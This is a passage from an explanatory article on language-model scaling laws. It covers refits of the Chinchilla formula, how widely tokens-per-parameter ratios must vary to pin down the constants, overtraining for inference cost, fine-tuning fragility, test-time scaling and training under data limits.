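Lopsidedness accounts for little of this. Llama 3's two exponents are almost equal, and in a simulation with those exponents and a deliberately drifting centre, only 0.2 percent of the compute was wasted. When the team removed the off-centre and nearly flat curves from the real data, the two methods agreed. The same filtering on the Chinchilla data reduced the estimated waste at Chinchilla's budget from 37.9 to 12.5 percent. These percentages are all measured against a direct fit of the loss formula, so they are only as reliable as that fit.

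### Do size and text act independently?

The formula itself may be wrong. It adds a term for model size to a term for the amount of training text, so a given increase in parameters lowers the loss by the same amount whether the model trains on 10 billion tokens or 10 trillion. In the formula that Kaplan and colleagues used in 2020, the reduction depends on the number of training tokens.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested the assumption at Meta on Farseer, a published set of 404 runs with models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters. They estimated from neighbouring runs how the benefit of extra parameters changes as the text grows. If the two penalties were independent, it wouldn't change at all. In fact extra parameters helped more when there was more text, across nearly the whole range. They proposed adding one exponent, k:

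L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, this is DeepMind's formula. The fits gave k = 0.41 for Farseer and 0.31 for 134 of Meta's own runs. On Farseer, the average error in predicting the loss of models larger than any in the fit fell from 1.5 to 0.5 percent. For the runs furthest beyond the fitted range in both model size and amount of training text, the error fell from 5.2 to 0.7 percent on Meta's runs but only from 2.5 to 2.3 percent on Farseer.

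The new exponent doesn't change the algebra of the optimum, because the values that minimize the sum in brackets also minimize its k-th power. But it changes the fitted constants, and therefore the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. Extrapolated from Farseer to 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the old formula gives about 380 tokens per parameter. The new one gives 20 to 40, as do two estimates that Videau and colleagues made from the slopes of the loss without assuming a formula.

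That is weak support for the rule of 20. Videau and colleagues describe 2 × 10²⁵ as one order of magnitude beyond the data, but the main Farseer grid ends at 4.1 × 10²¹, almost 5,000 times lower. The ratio also falls as compute grows, under both the new formula and the direct estimates. At the reported rates, it would be 2.5 to 3.6 times higher at the top of the grid than at 2 × 10²⁵, well above 20. But on Meta's own runs, the new formula gives a ratio that rises with compute. Videau and colleagues conclude that the direction of the trend depends on the data and the architecture, and add that the choice of learning rate and batch size can also affect it.

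The original Chinchilla runs give little reason to switch to the new formula. It gives k = 0.77 for those runs and predicts about as well as the old one, slightly better for longer training and slightly worse for larger models.

### How firmly do the runs fix the answer?

Any of these formulas can fit the same runs with quite different constants. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted DeepMind's formula to four published sets of runs, including 123 of the Chinchilla runs, and then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute budget in each set, the resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

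Some of that spread comes from imperfect fitting. The standard procedure's fitting error was 2 to 180 percent above the lowest possible. Mlodozeniec and Frei also averaged the errors and kept the optimizer's default settings, so their fits may have stopped early, as DeepMind's did. Their result is also about predicted loss, and two fits can give different floors, and so different losses for a huge model, but the same division of compute.

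A team's choice of runs affects how well the data determine that division. Suppose every run uses 20 tokens per parameter. The size and text penalties then shrink together as the models grow, and if α and β are nearly equal, the two are almost indistinguishable. The runs determine the sum of the penalties but not each one's share, and the best ratio depends on those shares.

In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), Kricheli, Reid and colleagues calculated how widely tokens-per-parameter ratios must vary to separate the two penalties. Of the 24 published experiments they checked, 13 fell short of this threshold. DeepMind's runs, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, exceeded it more than fivefold.

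They also trained models of 5 to 77 million parameters on Wikipedia to test how a poor choice of runs affects the exponent a. Runs with ratios between 1 and 5 gave a = 0.36, and a grid that varied model size and the amount of text separately gave 0.68. The second figure isn't trustworthy either, because its fit put the loss floor at zero, but the example shows how much the choice of runs alone can change the exponent.

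### What is still in dispute

Experiments at larger scales agree much better on how model size should grow. These are the exponents from the fits above, with what each implies for ten times the compute:

| Training runs and method | Exponent a | Model size | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, Epoch's refit | 0.51 | × 3.3 | × 0.94 |
| Llama 3, IsoFLOP method | 0.46 | × 2.9 | × 1.19 |
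| Farseer, DeepMind's formula | 0.49 | × 3.1 | × 1.07 |
| Farseer, formula with k | 0.56 | × 3.6 | × 0.78 |
| Farseer, direct estimates | 0.57 | × 3.7 | × 0.72 |
| Meta's own runs, formula with k | 0.46 | × 2.9 | × 1.18 |

All of these estimates are much closer to 0.5 than to OpenAI's 0.73. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite confirmations from Google's PaLM 2 team and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, although DeepSeek found that better text favoured fewer tokens per parameter. There is therefore good evidence that model size and training text should grow at roughly the same rate.

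The constants, the form of the equation and how the ratio changes with scale are still unsettled. Small differences in the exponent have large effects as compute grows. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, an exponent of a = 0.46 raises the best ratio of tokens to parameters by about two-thirds, while a = 0.57 cuts it by more than 60 percent. A ratio of 20 fits DeepMind's runs and the budget it used for Chinchilla, but a developer with a much larger budget or different data would need to measure the ratio again.

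## Why are many models now trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter?

The rule of 20 is meant to give the lowest loss for a given training budget, and it leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. That cost depends on the model's number of parameters, not on how long it was trained. A developer who expects heavy use can therefore save money overall by overtraining, which means training a smaller model on more text than is compute-optimal.

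### Adding the cost of use

In work first presented in 2023, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned DeepMind's problem around. Instead of fixing the compute and minimizing the loss, they fixed the loss and looked for the model size and amount of text that minimize

6 × N × D_train + 2 × N × D_inference

D_inference is the number of tokens the model will process for its users over its lifetime, counting both prompts and answers. The developer has to estimate it before training starts.

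Sardana and colleagues solved this numerically, but the condition at the optimum is short. Without inference, the size and text penalties balance when αA/N^α = βB/D^β, as before. With inference it becomes

αA/N^α = βB/D_train^β × (1 + D_inference/(3 × D_train))

If the model will process far fewer tokens for users than it does in training, the last factor is close to 1 and the ordinary optimum still holds. As use grows, the optimum shifts toward a smaller model trained on more text.

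"Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" gives the example of a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more tokens instead cuts the total compute for training and serving by 17 percent. But the calculation uses the constants published in the Chinchilla paper, so the 13-billion-parameter baseline already trains on more than 40 tokens per parameter.

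The next table shows a new, unpublished calculation using Epoch's refitted constants. All three models have the same predicted loss as Chinchilla.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Tokens served to break even with the 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | – |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 7.7 × 10²³ | 2.5 trillion |
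| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 1,680 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 24 trillion |

A model with half of Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters needs 30 percent more training compute to reach the same loss, but it uses 70 billion fewer operations for every token served. At 10 billion tokens a day, this saving offsets the extra training compute in about eight months. At about 9.4 trillion tokens served, 35 billion parameters is the size that minimizes training and serving compute combined, and the total is a quarter lower than Chinchilla's.

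Halving the model again is much less worthwhile. The 17.5-billion-parameter model needs over five times Chinchilla's training compute, and it uses less compute overall than the 35-billion-parameter model only after processing 66 trillion tokens in use. Below about 11 billion parameters, the size penalty alone exceeds Chinchilla's two penalties combined, so by this formula no amount of training text would let the model match Chinchilla.

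Counting operations understates the case for smaller models, because chips run less efficiently when generating text than in training. A model generates its answer one token at a time, which leaves most of the chip idle. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips reach 1 percent of their peak speed when generating text and 50 percent in training. They calculated that a Chinchilla-style 70-billion-parameter model that serves 2 trillion tokens uses only 1.3 percent more operations than the model of equal quality that minimizes compute, but costs 36 percent more than the one that minimizes cost.

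### Very long training runs

These calculations apply the loss formula well outside the range of the training runs used to fit it, most of which had fewer than 100 tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues therefore trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text. Only the smallest model went past 1,000. The loss kept falling in every case, and the average benchmark score rose as it fell. Harm de Vries had proposed that a model below a "critical size", about 30 percent of the compute-optimal size, could never match the compute-optimal model's loss, but they found no sign of such a limit.

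The formula did less well. When the team fitted it only to runs of up to 100 tokens per parameter, the formula overestimated the benefit of further text. The fitted curve became flatter each time they added longer runs, and the estimated loss floor, E, rose from 0.17 to 1.45 over the series of fits. None of the fits matched the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model. The figure of 3.6 trillion tokens in the table above may therefore be too low, and the figure of 29 trillion is even less certain.

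### Ratios in practice

Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 1,900 per parameter. By the 6ND estimate, this took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, a little more than Chinchilla's training did, though the model is about a ninth of the size. By the same estimate, Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 39 tokens per parameter. According to Czech and colleagues, developers commonly overtrain their small and medium models on purpose but often train their largest close to the compute-optimal point.

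According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in models with downloadable weights grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to August 2025. Recent models had reached around 400 tokens per parameter, about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. The table gives examples from developers' disclosures, including Qwen2-72B and Nemotron-4, which Epoch AI also lists.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
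|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX (Databricks) | 2024 | 132 billion | 36 billion | 12 trillion | 91 | 333 |
| Qwen2-72B (Alibaba) | 2024 | 73 billion | 73 billion | 7 trillion | 96 | 96 |
| Nemotron-4 (Nvidia) | 2024 | 340 billion | 340 billion | 9 trillion | 26 | 26 |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 2025 | 33 billion | 33 billion | 36 trillion | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 16 | 480 |
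| GLM-5 (Zhipu) | 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 38 | 710 |

DBRX, Kimi K2 and GLM-5 are mixture-of-experts models. Their layers contain many blocks, called experts, and a small routing network sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters that a given token passes through, called active parameters, determine the compute for training and inference, while the total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs. Kimi K2's ratio of training tokens to parameters is slightly below the Chinchilla ratio if we count all its parameters, and 24 times the Chinchilla ratio if we count only the active ones. Neither comparison is quite fair, because DeepMind derived its ratio from models that use every parameter for every token.

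Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the parameter or training token counts of their leading models, so outsiders can't calculate the ratio of tokens to parameters. Even a reliable figure for training compute would give only the product of the two counts.

### Are overtrained models harder to fine-tune?

Developers nearly always train a model further before release, for example to follow instructions. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, saved at different points in its training. Before fine-tuning, the versions trained on more text were always better. After fine-tuning on a set of conversations, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did about 3 percent worse at following instructions and about 2 percent worse on science questions than the version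 trained on 2.3 trillion. Its overall performance was no better than that of the version trained on half as much text.

To find out why, they trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on different amounts of text, then added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models trained on more text. Past a certain point, the extra damage outweighed what the model had gained from the extra text. Real fine-tuning showed the same pattern, especially at high learning rates.

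Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute much of this fragility to the falling learning rate in pretraining, which lets the model settle where a small change in the parameters raises the loss steeply. They also fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models and found that lower learning rates in fine-tuning preserved more of the models' general abilities, even when the models had learned the new task equally well.

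In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the pretraining instead. They used an optimizer that calculates each update from a nearby point with a higher loss, which steers training towards flatter regions. This roughly doubles the computation in each step, so in the larger test they used it only for the final 50 billion tokens, on an OLMo-2-1B model already trained on 4 trillion. The model then lost 31 percent less of its earlier ability after fine-tuning on mathematics, and 40 percent less when the team compressed its parameters to 4 bits each. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found another remedy. Models fine-tuned better after pretraining with stronger weight decay, a setting that continually shrinks the parameters.

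The harm is therefore real but partly avoidable, and the evidence for it comes from small models. Springer and colleagues did not find it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is about 430 tokens per parameter, well below the ratio at which the harm appeared in the smaller model.

### Repeated sampling and long reasoning

Some users have a model attempt the same problem many times. For the price of one attempt by a large model, a small one can make several. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added this choice to the optimization. They fixed both the training compute, 6ND, and the inference compute per token, 2Nk, where k is the number of attempts. One of their two formulas extends DeepMind's with a penalty for making few attempts:

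L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Both formulas favoured much smaller models and far more text than the Chinchilla rule. The team checked this with real models at 2.56 × 10¹⁹ training operations. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word, the inference budget allowed 27 attempts for a 37-million-parameter model trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter. It allowed two for the best model near the Chinchilla ratio, which had 455 million parameters. The small model got 49.9 percent right, compared with 27.3 percent for the large one. Overtrained models also did better on the other seven tasks. They kept their lead after fine-tuning on the three tasks where the team tried it, although the best ratio of tokens to parameters fell somewhat.

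These scores count a problem as solved if any attempt is correct. In practice, someone has to recognize the correct attempt, which is easy for code with tests but hard for many other tasks. All the models had fewer than 1 billion parameters, and some scores were very low. On one set of science questions, the overtrained model scored 0.14 percent, compared with 0.07 percent for the other model.

Long reasoning also favours smaller models, because it increases D_inference. If each answer takes ten times as many tokens, the 35-billion-parameter model in the earlier example saves enough inference compute to offset its extra training compute after a tenth as many answers. This assumes that the smaller model doesn't need to reason for longer than the larger one to reach the same quality. Roberts and colleagues tested only separate attempts, so their results don't show whether this is true.

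### Running out of text

Overtraining takes a lot of text, but even the Chinchilla rule calls for a great deal when models are very large. By the envelope method, a model with 1 trillion parameters needs 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters needs 216 trillion. Even the smaller amount is about nine times what DeepMind's text collection held.

These figures changed the debate over whether scaling alone could lead to general AI. After GPT-3, Gwern Branwen had argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that neural networks gain new abilities when trained with more data and compute. In July 2022 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued in "chinchilla's wild implications" that the limit was now data, not model size. The blogger concluded that more text would improve models greatly and more parameters very little, and that nobody had a clear account of how much usable text existed.

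That argument used the rounded constants printed in the Chinchilla paper. With those constants, even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a slightly higher loss than Chinchilla (1.941 against 1.937). With Epoch's constants, the infinitely large model would have the lower loss (1.949 against 1.974). The main point holds up better, since Gopher's text penalty is still 2.6 times its size penalty under Epoch's constants.

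Others replied that text would not run short until after 2026, and that laboratories had years to prepare, for instance by training on the same text several times. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that training sets could be as large as the whole stock of public human-written text as early as 2026. A shortage would make it harder to lower the loss, but it would not settle the question about general AI, because a scaling law predicts a model's loss, not what the model can do.

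### Training on the same text again

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to four passes (epochs) over the same text worked almost as well as new text, and that the benefit then faded. By the paper's formula, four passes are worth one pass over about 3.7 times as much new text, and no number of passes is worth more than about 16 times as much.

That formula has no term for overfitting, where a model memorizes its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for it that grows with the number of passes and model size, and shrinks with the amount of distinct text. They concluded that beyond some point, further repetition does harm and the compute is better used on a larger model. Much stronger weight decay than usual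 reduced the penalty by about 70 percent.

Researchers disagree about how large the model should become. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) give a formula in which each amount of text has a best model size, and a larger model does worse even with unlimited compute. But each of their fits assumes a fixed training recipe. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) found that the recipe needs to change with scale. In their experiments, the best weight decay rose by about 32 percent when the model doubled in size and by 58 percent when the number of passes over the text doubled.

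They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which adds parameters without the same risk of overfitting. On 100 million tokens of web text, the earlier recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ operations. The new recipe reached 3.27 with the same compute and went below 3.20 with ten times as much.

*Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, November 2026) extended this law to a fixed 5 trillion tokens. For that many tokens, the Chinchilla ratio would give a model of 250 billion parameters. At 10²⁹ operations, the extended law gives nearly 7,000 times as many parameters, summed over all the models in the ensemble, and the number keeps rising with compute.

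The direction of the result is easier to believe than the number, because the experiments used at most 400 million distinct tokens and models of up to 398 million parameters. Extrapolating to 5 trillion tokens is a 12,500-fold increase in text alone. The comparison also uses the ratio of 20, which applies only when a developer can add text along with parameters. If the text were capped at 5 trillion tokens and read once, a model would need 3.3 quadrillion parameters to use 10²⁹ operations, which is even larger than the proposed ensemble.

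Training methods have also changed since DeepMind fitted its constants. Baron and colleagues, for example, used Muon, a newer optimizer, instead of AdamW. Because the constants reflect the data and methods of 2022, developers can't rely on them to predict the loss of current models or their best ratio of tokens to parameters.
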